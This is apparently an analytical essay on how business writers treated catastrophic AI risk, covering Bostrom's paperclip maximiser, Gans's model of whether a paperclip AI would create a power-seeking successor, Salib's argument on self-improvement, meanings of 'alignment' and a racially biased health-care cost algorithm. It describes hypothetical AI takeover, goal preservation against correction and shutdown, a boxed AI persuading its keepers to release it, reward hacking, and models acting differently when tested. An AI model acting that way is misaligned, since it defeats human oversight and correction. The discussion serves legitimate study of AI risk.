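These experiments measured individual concern, but boards are usually limited by time. Participants could rate every harm highly, while directors who spend an hour on one subject have an hour less for others. In the first two surveys, Hoes and Gilardi also asked people to rank outcomes, which is closer to a board's situation because it requires them to set priorities, but their article concentrates on the ratings.

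The participants were members of the public who had read five headlines. An executive might spend several evenings with a book, discuss it with colleagues and then approve a budget, but none of the surveys studied that process. They also didn't test Siegel's version of the argument, that reading about powerful AI makes managers neglect modest machine-learning projects.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that institutions could be distracted even if individuals are not. It accepts that Hoes and Gilardi's result counts against a simple version of the distraction argument, but leaves open what happens to agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible. Similarly, a company could hire a specialist in extreme risks instead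 of someone to investigate complaints about its hiring software, even if no director cared less about discrimination.

Later critics have focused on institutions and power. Slashdot's *Are Warnings of Superintelligence 'Inevitability' Masking a Grab for Power?* quotes a December 2025 essay in Noema magazine, which argues that debates about extinction draw attention away from the warehouse worker whose every movement is dictated by an algorithm. It also describes the prophecy of superintelligence as a strategy for gaining power. Testing that charge would take evidence about who gets meetings with ministers, whose research receives money and which rules governments adopt as a result, which a survey of public concern can't provide.

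### Attending to both

The simplest reply to the distraction argument is that people can work on both kinds of risk. Price makes this argument in *Big bang, low bar*, his answer to a 2023 *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about an AI "doomsday" when AI already posed risks. He asks why people shouldn't care about short-term risks, long-term risks and the connections between them, and he recommends a joined-up approach because specialists may be inefficient if they work separately. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) takes a similar view of what the field should cover. It rejects a sharp boundary between catastrophic and other risks, although many researchers define AI safety as mainly or only about catastrophe.

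The reply is strongest where one measure addresses both existing and new risks. Lazar and colleagues called for institutions that reduce existing risks and better prepare society for new ones. In a company, a record of which AI systems are in use and who may switch them off would help with both biased decisions and agents that go wrong.

The reply works less well where the two concerns call for different measures. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* gives the example of removing bias and toxic material from training data, which may reduce present harm but do little about existential risk. A company with money for only one project would have to choose. The reply also gives no guidance on how much attention each risk deserves, so a board could agree to consider both and never address catastrophic risk.

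Most companies can include catastrophic AI risk in board discussions without giving up much time. A board that meets for 30 hours a year and spends one of them on the subject uses about 3% of its time. If the directors use that hour to find out which of the company's AI agents can act without approval and how long the business could run without them, the answers will also be useful when an ordinary supplier has an outage.

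## What the books did with the paperclip argument

Business writers who dismissed superintelligence were often responding to a story rather than an argument. Bostrom published the best-known story, about a machine that makes paperclips, eleven years before *Superintelligence*. Journalists, economists and management writers have retold it many times. The original is only a few sentences long, so it is easy to see what each writer kept and changed.

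### The original example

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) used the paperclip example twice. He first used it in a list of ways in which superintelligence would differ from earlier technologies, to show that artificial minds need not have humanlike motives. A superintelligence might have serving humanity as its highest goal, with no desire to revolt. It might equally have a "completely arbitrary" goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, and resist any attempt to change it. Bostrom used the example again to show how developers could fail. A well-meaning team of programmers makes a big mistake in designing the machine's goals, and the machine turns first the earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories.

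The harm in this example comes from a machine competently pursuing a badly chosen goal. The programmers mean well, and the machine has no grudge against them. It doesn't have to be conscious either, since Bostrom left open whether such a machine would have an inner life. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) explains that a better understanding of people wouldn't prevent the harm. An intelligent AI might correctly predict that people would disapprove of an action and take it anyway, because its objective gives their disapproval no weight.

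In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom put the machine in a factory, where its designers give it an ordinary instruction to maximise production and it does so far beyond anything they intended. In the 2003 version, the designers had given it the goal by mistake. Managers may find the factory version easier to grasp because they have seen staff chase a sales target too hard. But it also invites the reply that someone should have asked for only a million paperclips. Bostrom's answer, as Gans recounts it, is that a machine that reasons in probabilities can never be completely sure it has made exactly a million. It therefore has a reason to keep counting and to keep building computers that help it count better, which could also use up everything.

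The wiki entry *Squiggle Maximizer*, formerly "Paperclip maximizer", now describes a machine whose goal is to make tiny molecular squiggles shaped like paperclips. The new name suits a goal that nobody meant to give the machine, since no customer would order such squiggles.

The paperclip example illustrates two of the four premises in Bostrom's full argument, that a machine's intelligence does not determine its goals and that gaining power helps achieve most goals. It doesn't prove either premise, though Bostrom argued for both in 2012. The example assumes the other two premises, that a machine could become too capable for anyone to compete with and that nobody would get a second chance to correct it. It also gives no probability for the programmers' mistake.

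Even the step from a bad goal to a grab for power is open to dispute. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025), a philosophy paper that takes the danger of a takeover seriously, considers the objection that an AGI might find a more effective way to reach its goal than gathering power in general. It concludes that extensive empirical evidence would be needed to settle the question. The paperclip story therefore describes how a catastrophe could happen, but on its own it gives little reason to expect one.

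In the same paper as the paperclip example, Bostrom concluded that the overall risk seemed lowest if people built superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible", because it could help them deal with other existential risks, such as a war fought with advanced nanotechnology.

### Two faithful retellings

Martin Ford, who writes about technology and the economy, presented the example to business readers through an interview with Bostrom in *Architects of Intelligence* (2018), a collection of interviews with people who work on AI. In the interview (chapter 5), Ford describes a system that pursues its goal without common sense and turns the universe into paperclips. Bostrom calls this a "cartoon example" that stands for a wider category of failures.

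In Bostrom's telling, the AI starts out dumb. As it gets smarter it runs the factory better, and the pleased owner wants more of the same. It finds only later, when it is very capable, that taking control away from people would produce even more paperclips. This should interest a business reader, because good early results are no evidence that the later stages will be safe, and the owner has a commercial reason to keep going. Bostrom also says he isn't worried about a machine that hates people or rebels after a sudden "spark of consciousness".

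Ford asks why a superintelligence wouldn't change its goal, as people do all the time. Bostrom replies that the machine would judge any new goal by its present one, and so would have a reason not to switch. In 2003 he had made the same point by arguing that a friend who really cares about you also wants to go on caring about you. But he concedes to Ford that a machine that is in a hurry, or only about as capable as a person, might accidentally corrupt its goal while changing itself to think better.

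In the interview, Bostrom also distinguishes superintelligence from killer robots. He would like the world to avoid an arms race in autonomous weapons, but he doubts that a rule requiring human approval would achieve much if the human is a 19-year-old who must press a red button whenever a screen shows "Fire". He treats autonomous weapons as a near-term problem and thinks people get confused when they throw near-term and long-term questions "into the same pot".

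A manager could learn a lot from Bostrom's chapter in Ford's book, but it gives them nothing to act on. Bostrom wanted more resources for safety research, but in 2018 he saw no need yet to regulate superintelligence and thought it was too early to involve governments.

Mollick gives alignment a prominent place in *Co-Intelligence*. "Aligning the Alien", the second of nine chapters, runs to 19 pages and comes just before the chapter with his four rules for working with AI. He credits Bostrom and presents the paperclip machine as the most famous illustration of the alignment problem. At least one reader seems to have understood the main idea. *Living and working with AI*, a blogger's notes on the book, gives the lesson of the paperclips as "there's no reason AI should follow our ethics", which is a fair plain-language version of the orthogonality thesis.

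Mollick then argues against dwelling on the apocalypse. He thinks that treating AI mainly as a question of whether a few companies build a superintelligence takes agency and responsibility away from almost everyone outside Silicon Valley and the top of government. The rest of the chapter covers nearer problems, including biased training data, the contract workers who train chatbots to behave, and criminals who might trick chatbots into helping them. Near the end of the book, he tells readers to worry less about one giant apocalypse and more about the "many small catastrophes" that AI can bring.

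Mollick's argument differs from the one about distraction. He wants his readers to feel that their own choices matter, while Hanna and Bender wanted regulators to pay attention to people AI was already harming. His advice is sensible for a manager, who can prevent some small catastrophes but probably can't stop a large one. However, the risk of a large catastrophe is no lower just because few people can influence it.

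Mollick's four rules are to always invite AI to the table, to be the human in the loop, to treat AI like a person, and to assume that today's AI is the worst you will ever use. All four would be the same if he had left out the paperclip argument. He also calls for companies, governments, researchers and the public to work together on norms and standards, but this is too general to check. By the deletion test, catastrophic risk counts as speculative in *Co-Intelligence*, although Mollick explains it accurately.

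### The machine that wakes up

Mollick's third rule fits awkwardly with the paperclip example, because Bostrom introduced the paperclips to stop people from assuming that a machine would have human motives. Mollick acknowledges the tension in Knowledge at Wharton's *Co-Intelligence*, an article about the book from his business school. He calls it an "interesting trap" that the best way to work with AI is to treat it like a person, when it is really a software process.

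The article then moves from treating AI like a person to a doomsday scenario in which people imagine a "robot uprising", and reports that Mollick thinks computers are unlikely to become sentient. This passage is a paraphrase, so the wording may be the article writer's and not Mollick's. Either way, people who read only the article would conclude that the danger depends on sentience, even though the chapter describes a machine that is dangerous without being sentient.

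Retellings of this kind make three common changes to the original, and each one invites an easy reply:

| Retelling | What it changes | The easy reply | Why the reply misses the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| The machine wakes up | Consciousness replaces competence as the source of danger | Computers don't feel anything | A machine can plan well without feeling anything |
| The machine gains a will of its own | A new goal replaces the one its designers gave it | Software only does what people program it to do | The paperclip machine does what people programmed it to do |
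| The machine is a killer robot | Killing becomes the purpose instead of a side effect | Nobody is building a robot army | The paperclip machine needs resources, not an army |

People who argue against worrying often describe a machine with a will of its own. Adjaoute does so in *Inside AI*. The essay in Persuasion describes the fear that systems will "reprogram themselves to adopt new, self-directed goals", then calls this a familiar scenario from science fiction. Bostrom feared almost the opposite, that a machine would hold on to the goal it already had. The difference matters to a company because a machine that spontaneously acquires new aims sounds like magic, whereas managers see less extreme cases of a bad instruction followed too well every year.

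Changing a single verb can alter the argument. Innovation Toronto's *Frankenstein's paperclips*, a repost of an article from The Economist, asks readers to imagine an AI that "decides" to amass as many paperclips as possible. In Bostrom's version, the programmers gave it that goal by mistake. The article still makes his serious point that AIs need not have human motives, but a reader who remembers the opening might think the machine chose its own goal.

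Replacing the paperclip machine with killer robots changes the argument more, because it substitutes hostility for instrumental convergence. In the original, the machine harms people because they are in the way or because it can use what they need. It doesn't need a body to be dangerous. Bostrom suggested that a superintelligence on an isolated computer might persuade its keepers through a text window to let it out. Neither Ammanath's assurance about Terminators nor evidence that today's robots are clumsy addresses this danger.

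A text can mention *The Terminator* without distorting the argument. *AI and the paperclip problem* (2023), a repost of Gans's June 2018 column for the economics site VoxEU, correctly explains the AI's goal, its need for resources and its reason to avoid being switched off. Gans adds "think The Terminator" only when the AI starts to fight people because they threaten its goal. He has explained the mechanism by then, although many readers will probably remember the film better. Bostrom's own language also made the machine sound a lot like a film villain, since he wrote that it would resist interference "with all its might".

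### Gans's model of a cautious machine

Gans, who co-wrote *Prediction Machines*, accepted most of Bostrom's assumptions in the paperclip argument, added two of his own, and showed that the conclusion changed. He first posted the paper in November 2017, and the journal *AI & Society* published it in 2026. In a Digitopoly blog post from the time of the preprint, *Can a superintelligence self-regulate and not destroy us?*, he wrote that the argument had always bothered him and that he wondered whether people were missing something obvious.

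Economists call a similar difficulty the principal-agent problem, in which one party has to get another with different aims to act on its behalf. An employer might offer a bonus, for example. Gans thinks such tools are too imperfect to rely on when the agent could destroy everything. He asks instead whether the AI would choose to become that powerful.

Gans starts with what the economists Piccione and Rubinstein called a jungle economy. People in a normal market get resources by exchange, but in the jungle a stronger agent takes everything a weaker one has without losing anything, and the weak can't form alliances. The model contains many people, with strengths from 0 to 1, and one AI that turns resources into paperclips. A person of strength $s$ holds an amount $f(s)$ of resources. If the AI is stronger than everyone and can always use more resources, it ends up with all of them. Gans sees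 this as the essence of the paperclip argument, because the AI can take everything and has a reason to.

The next step is to ask how the AI got into that position. Paperclips currently require certain metals, so an AI that wanted to use the whole planet would first have to learn how to make them from other materials. It would also have to gain power, because a newly activated AI has none. Suppose that reaching strength $y$ costs $c(y)$. The AI then chooses $y$ to make this amount as large as possible:

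$$\int_0^y f(s)\,ds - c(y)$$

The first term is everything held by people weaker than $y$, and the second is the resources needed to become strong enough to take it. If each further person holds more than it takes to overpower them, the AI keeps going until nobody is stronger. The resources for each step must also come from what the AI has already taken, so overpowering the weakest people must require none.

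Up to this point Gans has only reproduced Bostrom's result. He then adds two assumptions about self-improvement:

- An AI can improve itself only by creating other AIs with specialised goals.
- Gaining power requires an AI that specialises in gaining power.

He defends them by pointing to the advantages of specialisation, which Charles Babbage applied to mental work in 1832. Together they mean that the paperclip AI can't become powerful by itself and has to create a second AI to do it.

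Gans says that a creator faces a control problem if its creation has different interests, is stronger than the creator, and wants more resources than the creator and everyone weaker than the creator hold. The creator can itself be an AI. If a paperclip AI creates a power-seeking AI, the new AI will take everyone's resources, including its creator's, and use them to gain more power. That leaves nothing for paperclips, so the paperclip AI refuses to create it.

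Gans argues that the paperclip AI will still create research AIs, because they have no power to take anything and would refuse to create a power-seeking AI for the same reason the paperclip AI does. The paperclip AI remains weak and has to trade for what it needs, so Gans concludes that its existence can't make people worse off.

This last step depends on the trades being fair. An AI that could talk people into terrible bargains might do a lot of damage without seizing anything. The model also sharply separates research from power, but a research AI that discovers a better way to extract metal from buildings has made its owner more powerful, whatever the AI's goal.

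### The choice in numbers

The following numbers are an illustration and do not come from Gans. Suppose people hold 100 units of resources, spread evenly from the weakest person to the strongest, and the paperclip AI has 5 units it got by trading. Gaining power over everyone takes 40 units, and gaining power over the weaker half takes 20. Each unit left over makes 1,000 paperclips.

| What the paperclip AI does | Units left for paperclips | Paperclips |
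|---|---|---|
| Stays weak and trades | 5 | 5,000 |
| Gains power over half the people itself | 5 + 50 − 20 = 35 | 35,000 |
| Gains power over everyone itself | 5 + 100 − 40 = 65 | 65,000 |
| Creates a separate power-seeking AI | 0 | 0 |

If the AI can gain power itself, it takes over, because doing so yields 65,000 paperclips, the largest number in the table. Gans's assumptions rule out the second and third rows, which leaves the AI to choose 5,000 paperclips over none.

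The zero in the last row assumes that the new AI is certain to keep everything. Now suppose there is a probability $p$ that it hands over all the resources as its creator intended, and that otherwise the creator gets nothing. An AI that maximises the expected number of paperclips will take the risk if

$$p \times 65{,}000 > 5{,}000$$

which is true whenever $p$ is above 1/13, or about 7.7%. The larger the prize, the lower this threshold. If a successful power-seeker could deliver a trillion paperclips, a chance of just over one in 200 million would be enough.

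This is a serious problem for Gans. In Digitopoly he wrote that the paperclip AI would have to be 100 percent certain of keeping control, or it would worry that self-improvement would lead to its doom. That is true only of an extremely risk-averse AI. An AI for which each extra paperclip mattered less than the one before would be somewhat cautious, and a patient AI might wait until its odds improved. But the machine in Bostrom's example is trying to make as many paperclips as possible, so it seems more willing to take risks.

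### Can an AI improve itself and keep its goal?

The main objection to Gans is to his assumption that an AI can improve only by creating another AI. If it can make itself more capable and keep its goal, it faces no threat from a new AI, the second and third rows of the table are available again, and it takes over. Gans raised this objection himself. He wrote that he could not answer it in his paper, and that AI researchers and philosophers should concentrate on it to find out how likely a paperclip apocalypse is. He also denied that the paper was a call for complacency. The paper is considerably more careful than *Prediction Machines*, which jokes about the end of the world.

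Bostrom's argument about friendship doesn't settle the question, because it gives a machine a reason to keep its goal but doesn't show that the machine would know how. He also limited the argument to machines with a definite top goal written into their design.

A paperclip AI could copy its goal into its successor, which might seem an easy solution. People can't do the same with human values, because nobody has managed to write them down. Gans considers a version in which the paperclip AI tells the new AI to gather resources and hand them over. Once it has done so, the new AI has no further purpose and should switch itself off. But switching off is irreversible, and the new AI can't be sure that nobody will need it again, so it may stay on and keep gathering power, using resources that its creator wanted for paperclips.

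Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, gives a fuller reply in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024). His argument is close to Gans's but doesn't use an economic model. In his retelling from the machine's side, the paperclip AI builds a stronger AI to collect the world's steel, and realises its mistake when the steel AI starts to take apart the computers the paperclip AI runs on.

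Salib gives two reasons why copying the goal might fail. First, if an AI gets credit only for the paperclips it makes itself and passes on that exact rule, its successor would get credit only for its own paperclips and become a stronger competitor. The AI could avoid this by making both systems maximise the same score, stored in the same place. The second, deeper problem is that training may not give an AI the goal its programmers wrote down. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, yet people pursue food and sex and mostly don't care how many genes they pass on. An AI trained to make paperclips might similarly come to value collecting steel. If a smarter successor found that aluminium paperclips were cheaper, it would stop collecting the steel its creator valued.

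Such an AI couldn't copy its real goal, because the goal would be encoded in a network it couldn't read. It would first have to solve much the same problem that human researchers face. When readers objected that an AI might modify itself rather than build a successor, Salib, posting as petersalib, replied that the risk is the same, because the modified AI might have different goals and would then want to keep them.

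Theoretical work gives this reply some support. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) points out that an earlier proof of goal preservation assumed a perfect maximiser. If an agent sometimes fails to choose the best action, its alignment with its original goal can deteriorate exponentially as it modifies itself. Ignorance about the world doesn't have this effect. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (October 2026), a survey, reports that the formal results on keeping goals apply to idealised agents, and that experiments have found alignment shifting over a limited number of updates. It is still unknown whether goals last through longer sequences of updates in systems based on language models.

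These findings show that an AI would have good reason to be cautious, but not that it would be. An AI that didn't notice the danger would improve itself anyway and let its goals drift, and a superintelligence whose goal had changed from making paperclips to making staples would be no safer for people. Salib therefore thinks the outcome depends on the order in which an AI acquires three abilities: improving itself, recognising the risk of doing so, and aligning its successors.

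If the AI recognises the risk first, it stops until it has solved alignment. If it learns to align its successors before it would have stopped, it improves itself as far as it can. He expects recognition to come first because it is the easiest of the three, and notes that even GPT-4 could explain the standard arguments about AI risk. But an AI that can explain a danger may not act on it, just as people who know the dangers of smoking may still smoke.

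An AI also may not see its successor as a separate party. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) argues that a successor may inherit a model's objective and preferences, so some ideas of what the model is would include the successor. A model that saw itself this way would have much less to fear from a stronger successor than Gans assumes. It would also have a reason to reproduce itself in the successor instead of following its developers' instructions.

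A further problem is that Gans assumes some human will switch on a dangerous AI regardless of the control problem. If the control problem doesn't stop people, it may not stop every AI either. Some could be reckless, and others might fear that a rival would improve first. Salib answers that AIs may be better than people at making binding agreements not to race, and cites recent work in game theory.

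People might also make the decision for the AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) stresses that recursive improvement can happen across a whole research operation of AI agents, human staff, automated tests and computers, and doesn't require one AI to rewrite itself. Developers already use their current models to help build the next ones. A paperclip AI's caution would not protect anyone if the engineers built its stronger successor anyway.

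Gans also warned, in a 2018 column reposted as *AI and the paperclip problem*, that people who deliberately build power-seeking AIs could endanger humanity more than the paperclip-maker does. His later work is about those people and the companies that employ them. In *Can Socially Minded Governance Control the Artificial General Intelligence Beast?*, Gans (2025) assumes that the risks of AGI are real, that safe products are possible and that some funders would pay for them even at the cost of profit. He concludes that socially minded governance can't control AGI, because those funders would be unable to minimise the harm from unrestricted products that other companies might release.

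## How the meaning of alignment changed between safety research and business advice

Safety researchers call the paperclip machine a failure of alignment, because its makers gave it a goal they did not want it to pursue. Books for managers use the same word, but often for something much easier to achieve. At least four meanings were in use between 2015 and 2025:

- A system is aligned with its designers' *intentions* if it pursues the goal they meant to give it.
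- It is aligned with *human values* if it acts on what people in general care about, or ought to.
- It is aligned with a company's *principles* if it fits the company's own statement of ethics.
- A project is aligned with a company's *strategy* if it serves the company's commercial aims.

Suppose a lender wants, and gets, a chatbot that frightens borrowers into paying debts they don't owe. The chatbot matches the lender's intentions and probably its strategy, but it violates human values. Whether it also violates the lender's written principles depends on how vague they are.

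### Intentions and values in safety research

In Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell uses a command on an old computer to explain alignment in the sense of doing what users intend. When she made a typing error, she could enter "DWIM", short for "Do What I Mean", and the machine would guess what she had wanted. It was right surprisingly often. Alignment researchers want far more capable systems to do the same when users give ambiguous or mistaken instructions.

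An AI system that does what its user intends can still cause harm if the user intends harm. Korinek and Balwit, writing for the *Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*, therefore separate direct alignment, with whoever operates the system, from social alignment, with everyone it affects. A lender's chatbot that does what the lender wants but harms borrowers has only direct alignment. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) instead separates the technical question of how to encode values so that a system reliably acts on them from the normative question of which values to encode. A company can write an ethics statement, which addresses the normative question, without starting on the technical one.

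The company meaning is partly right. Burden defines an aligned system as one that behaves according to the values of "a person, an institution, or humanity as a whole", and a company is an institution. But this definition concerns how the system behaves, which a manager can't establish by comparing a product description with a list of principles.

### *Human Compatible* and *The Alignment Problem*

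In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of a leading AI textbook, explains at length what it means to align AI with people's intentions. He argues that AI researchers have long followed a "standard model", in which people give a machine a fixed objective and judge it by how well it achieves that objective. If the objective is wrong, a more capable machine does more damage. Russell wants machines to pursue people's objectives while remaining uncertain what those are. He expects such a machine to ask permission, accept correction and let people switch it off.

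Russell's everyday example is the software that chooses posts on social media, which companies typically design to maximise clicks. It can do this by showing people what they like, but also by changing people until their clicks are easier to predict, and Russell thinks that people with extreme political views are more predictable. He goes well beyond the evidence when he blames this software for a resurgence of fascism, among other things. Slate Star Codex, a blog that reviewed the book favourably, cited studies that found no such effect. The reviewer also noticed that Russell makes superintelligence sound respectable by starting with failures readers have already heard of, attributing them to systems that did what people told them rather than what people wanted, and then arguing that more capable systems will have the same problem.

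Russell rejects one common view of alignment, that it means putting human values into machines. In a passage Gardels reprints in *Human-Compatible AI*, Russell complains that people keep asking whose values he plans to put in. He uses "value" as economists use "utility", to mean how desirable anything is to somebody, "from pizza to paradise". The confusion is understandable, since Russell himself wrote of a "failure of value alignment" in an essay for OpenMind. He would rather talk about preferences, and he calls "putting in values" the mistake to avoid, because a small error could be catastrophic. He thinks machines should instead learn to predict what each person would prefer, which might take billions of separate models. He accepts that somebody must still make trade-offs when people's preferences conflict.

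In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell says he wants to do more than shape technology to fit human values, because people can't necessarily put those values into words. By that reasoning, a company ethics statement with five written principles may help employees but make a poor specification for a machine.

Catastrophic risk is core to *Human Compatible*. Russell asks his colleagues to replace part of the foundations of their field, and he would have much less reason to ask this without the danger of losing control of AI.

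In *The Alignment Problem* (2020), the science writer Brian Christian used "alignment" more broadly. His web page for the book groups hiring software with gender bias, and bail software that appears to treat Black and white defendants differently, with "potentially existential risks". His definition, quoted in a review also titled *The Alignment Problem*, combines values and intentions by requiring models to "capture our norms and values", understand what people intend and do what people want.

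Christian explained his reasons to Wiblin and Harris (2021), in *Brian Christian on the alignment problem*. When he began the book in 2016, Bostrom had warned about existential risk, and Cathy O'Neil had warned about everyday algorithms in *Weapons of Math Destruction*. Christian suspected that the people responding to these warnings were working on the same project. In his view, people want a system to do what they want, whether it is a parole formula with six parameters or a language model with 100 billion. About half of those he asked agreed.

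One of his favourite examples is a simulated bicycle. In the 1990s, Danish researchers were training a program to ride it to a destination. The program would hardly ever get there by chance, so they also gave it points for moving closer. It learned to ride in circles as fast as possible, because it earned points on half of each circle and lost none on the other half. The researchers needed to base the points on where the bicycle was, so that moving away lost as many points as moving closer earned. Managers face the same problem when they pay a bonus for new accounts and staff open accounts nobody uses.

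Christian found that data scientists at ordinary companies were interested in these ideas. He said that even a firm selling glasses online has to think about bias and about what its system is maximising. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, endorsed the book. Christian also pointed out that many theoretical papers describe one human building one robot, whereas a company using OpenAI's GPT-3 was renting a model that it could not retrain at will and that OpenAI could withdraw. A buyer therefore has to consider the supplier's intentions as well as its own.

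*The Alignment Problem* describes research more than it gives advice, so the deletion test does not work well for it. Existential risk is still part of the reason for much of that research.

Some safety researchers have since used "alignment" more narrowly. In his 2025 textbook *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, Hendrycks uses the heading "Alignment" for deception, cheating on evaluations, treacherous turns and the pursuit of power. He discusses fairness three chapters later, under "Beneficial AI and Machine Ethics". He mostly treats biased hiring software, which Christian had counted as an alignment problem, as a separate subject.

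### From society's values to company policy

Virginia Dignum, a computer scientist at Umeå University in Sweden, served on the European Commission's expert group on AI. Her *Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (2019) belongs to the human-values tradition, but it shifts attention from the machine to the people around it. A review by Yorke-Smith (2020) quotes her view that "our own role", rather than any feature of the systems, makes AI responsible. In a later keynote with the same main title, Dignum (2022) spoke of ensuring "the alignment of AI systems with our societies' principles and values".

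Russell is concerned with what a machine is pursuing, while Dignum is concerned with what its makers and users decided and who is responsible for it. Her ART framework stands for accountability, responsibility and transparency, and she names regulation, certification and codes of conduct as ways to put responsibility into practice. Certificates and codes have the advantage that an inspector can check them, but they don't establish what a system will do in a situation nobody anticipated. Yorke-Smith also thought the book needed case studies and wondered who would read it. Dignum discusses superintelligence only briefly, in the last chapter, so catastrophic risk is not central to her advice.

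Later guides kept the language of values, as in the section "Aligning Human Values and AI Objectives" in Ammanath's *Trustworthy AI* and the chapter "Value Alignment" in Watson's *Taming the Machine*. Ammanath's heading still mentions the system's objectives, the part of the problem that concerns Russell. A guide loses that part when it replaces human values with the company's own. Blackman's guardrails in *Ethical Machines*, such as a promise never to sell customer data, set out for employees what the company will and won't do. These rules are useful, but the company both writes them and decides whether it has complied.

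The strategy meaning of alignment came separately from management writers, who spoke of aligning computer systems with business strategy long before companies worried about AI. In *Prediction Machines*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb advise ranking AI tools by their expected return, which is one way to achieve this kind of alignment. A board could put "AI alignment" on its agenda and discuss only whether its projects support the five-year plan.

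### A health-care algorithm that predicted cost

An American health-care algorithm shows why it matters which meaning of alignment a manager has in mind. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied software that hospitals and insurers used to find patients for extra care, such as help from dedicated nurses. By industry estimates, tools of this kind scored about 200 million Americans a year. Blackman's Optum example concerns the same algorithm, though the researchers did not name its maker.

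The researchers used the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically put forward patients at or above the 97th percentile of the risk score for the programme, and asked doctors to consider it for those above the 55th. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and white patients 3.8, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same score. The researchers then simulated a fairer list by replacing healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of those put forward automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

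The algorithm did not use race. It used insurance claims to predict how much each patient would cost in the following year, and it did so fairly well for both groups. If $R$ is the risk score and $E$ means the average, then:

$$E[\text{cost} \mid R, \text{Black}] \approx E[\text{cost} \mid R, \text{white}]$$

$$E[\text{illness} \mid R, \text{Black}] > E[\text{illness} \mid R, \text{white}]$$

Black and white patients with the same score cost about the same, but the Black patients were sicker. In the top 5% of scores, for instance, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059. However, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. The researchers suggest that Black patients may have had trouble getting to a clinic or taking time off work, distrusted doctors, or faced discrimination from them. A model that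 predicted spending accurately would therefore underestimate how sick Black patients were.

To see how much the choice of target mattered, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three models on the same kind of data, again without race, and looked at the patients each one placed in the top 3%:

| What the model predicts | Share of all costs in the top group | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top group |
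|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost, from emergencies and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the target from cost to illness nearly doubled the share of Black patients, and the model became only somewhat worse at finding patients with high costs. The manufacturer repeated the main analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found that, at equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. A new target that combined health with cost reduced the difference by 84%, to 7,758.

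### The same case told twice

When this case is presented as an example of bias, the problem is that the algorithm gave Black patients less help than equally sick white patients. A manager will then want to compare results by race, look for unrepresentative data and send the system to an ethics committee. This framing puts the harmed patients first, and nobody would have found the problem without comparing results by race. But the manager could easily choose the wrong fix or check. Removing race from the data would achieve nothing because the algorithm already ignored it, and an auditor who compared predicted with actual costs would have judged the system fair.

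If the problem is described as one of objectives, the maker wanted to find people who needed care but built a system that found people who would be expensive. A manager would then ask what exactly the system predicts and when that differs from what the hospital wants. This approach leads directly to the remedy that worked, and it may also help others, such as white patients in remote areas who are ill but rarely see a doctor. One weakness is that a manager who simply switched to counting diagnoses would still miss anyone whose illness no doctor had diagnosed, and might not notice without comparing groups.

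Each meaning of alignment gives its own verdict on the original algorithm:

| Aligned with | Verdict on the cost-based algorithm |
|---|---|
| Designers' intentions | Yes if they wanted the costliest patients, no if they wanted the sickest |
| Human values | No, because sicker people got less help |
| Company principles | Yes if the principle is to ignore race, no if it is equal care for equal need |
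| Business strategy | Apparently yes, because the programme was partly meant to save money |

It is unclear whether the designers meant to predict sickness or cost. Obermeyer and colleagues call cost a reasonable choice, since it was common across the industry and saving money was among the programme's aims. The designers may never have had to choose between the two, because sicker patients usually cost more to treat.

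### When a human reviewer helps

Business guides often recommend a human reviewer for such problems. Mollick tells readers to be the human in the loop, and Daugherty and Wilson recommend human checkpoints. The hospital had such checkpoints, where doctors received information about patients above the 55th percentile and could decide whom to enrol, but only 19.2% of the patients enrolled were Black. Randomly picking the same number of patients from each band of scores would have given 18.3%, a difference that could easily be chance. Picking the patients in each band with the worst predicted health would have given 26.9%.

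The doctors were at a disadvantage in spotting the bias because they considered patients one at a time, and it was visible only across thousands. Patients who scored below the 55th percentile also never reached them.

Human review is still central to Russell's proposal, and a small calculation shows what it depends on. The numbers here are an illustration and not Russell's. Suppose an AI assistant proposes an action that has a 70% chance of being worth $50 to its user and a 30% chance of costing $100. If it simply acts, the average gain is $5. If it asks first, and the user approves every good action but catches only a fraction $q$ of the bad ones, the average gain is:

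$$0.7 \times 50 - 0.3 \times 100 \times (1 - q) = 5 + 30q$$

The gain rises from $5 to $35 if the user catches every bad action, but only to $8 if the user catches a tenth of them, before counting the cost of the user's time.

For many business errors, $q$ is high. Anyone watching the bicycle would see it going in circles, and a customer service employee can spot a chatbot offering refunds the company doesn't give. But $q$ falls when the work is too long or too difficult for the reviewer to judge. A manager with an hour to approve 50,000 lines of software can read only a small part of them. Automated tests can catch some software errors, but a hospital has no comparable test of whether a care plan is right for a patient.

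Review also becomes less reliable if a system behaves differently when people are examining it. A company might measure $q$ in a pilot, find that staff catch 95% of errors, and assume they will do as well after launch. That assumption works for the cost algorithm, which calculates the same score whether or not anyone is studying it. It is less safe for recent language models, which increasingly distinguish tests from real use, as Bengio and colleagues reported in 2026. Adding reviewers to the pilot won't solve this, because they would all see the same unrepresentative behaviour. Monitoring the system after launch and limiting what it can do without approval would help more, though neither guarantees that anyone will notice a failure in time.

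### Whether the looser meaning did more good than harm

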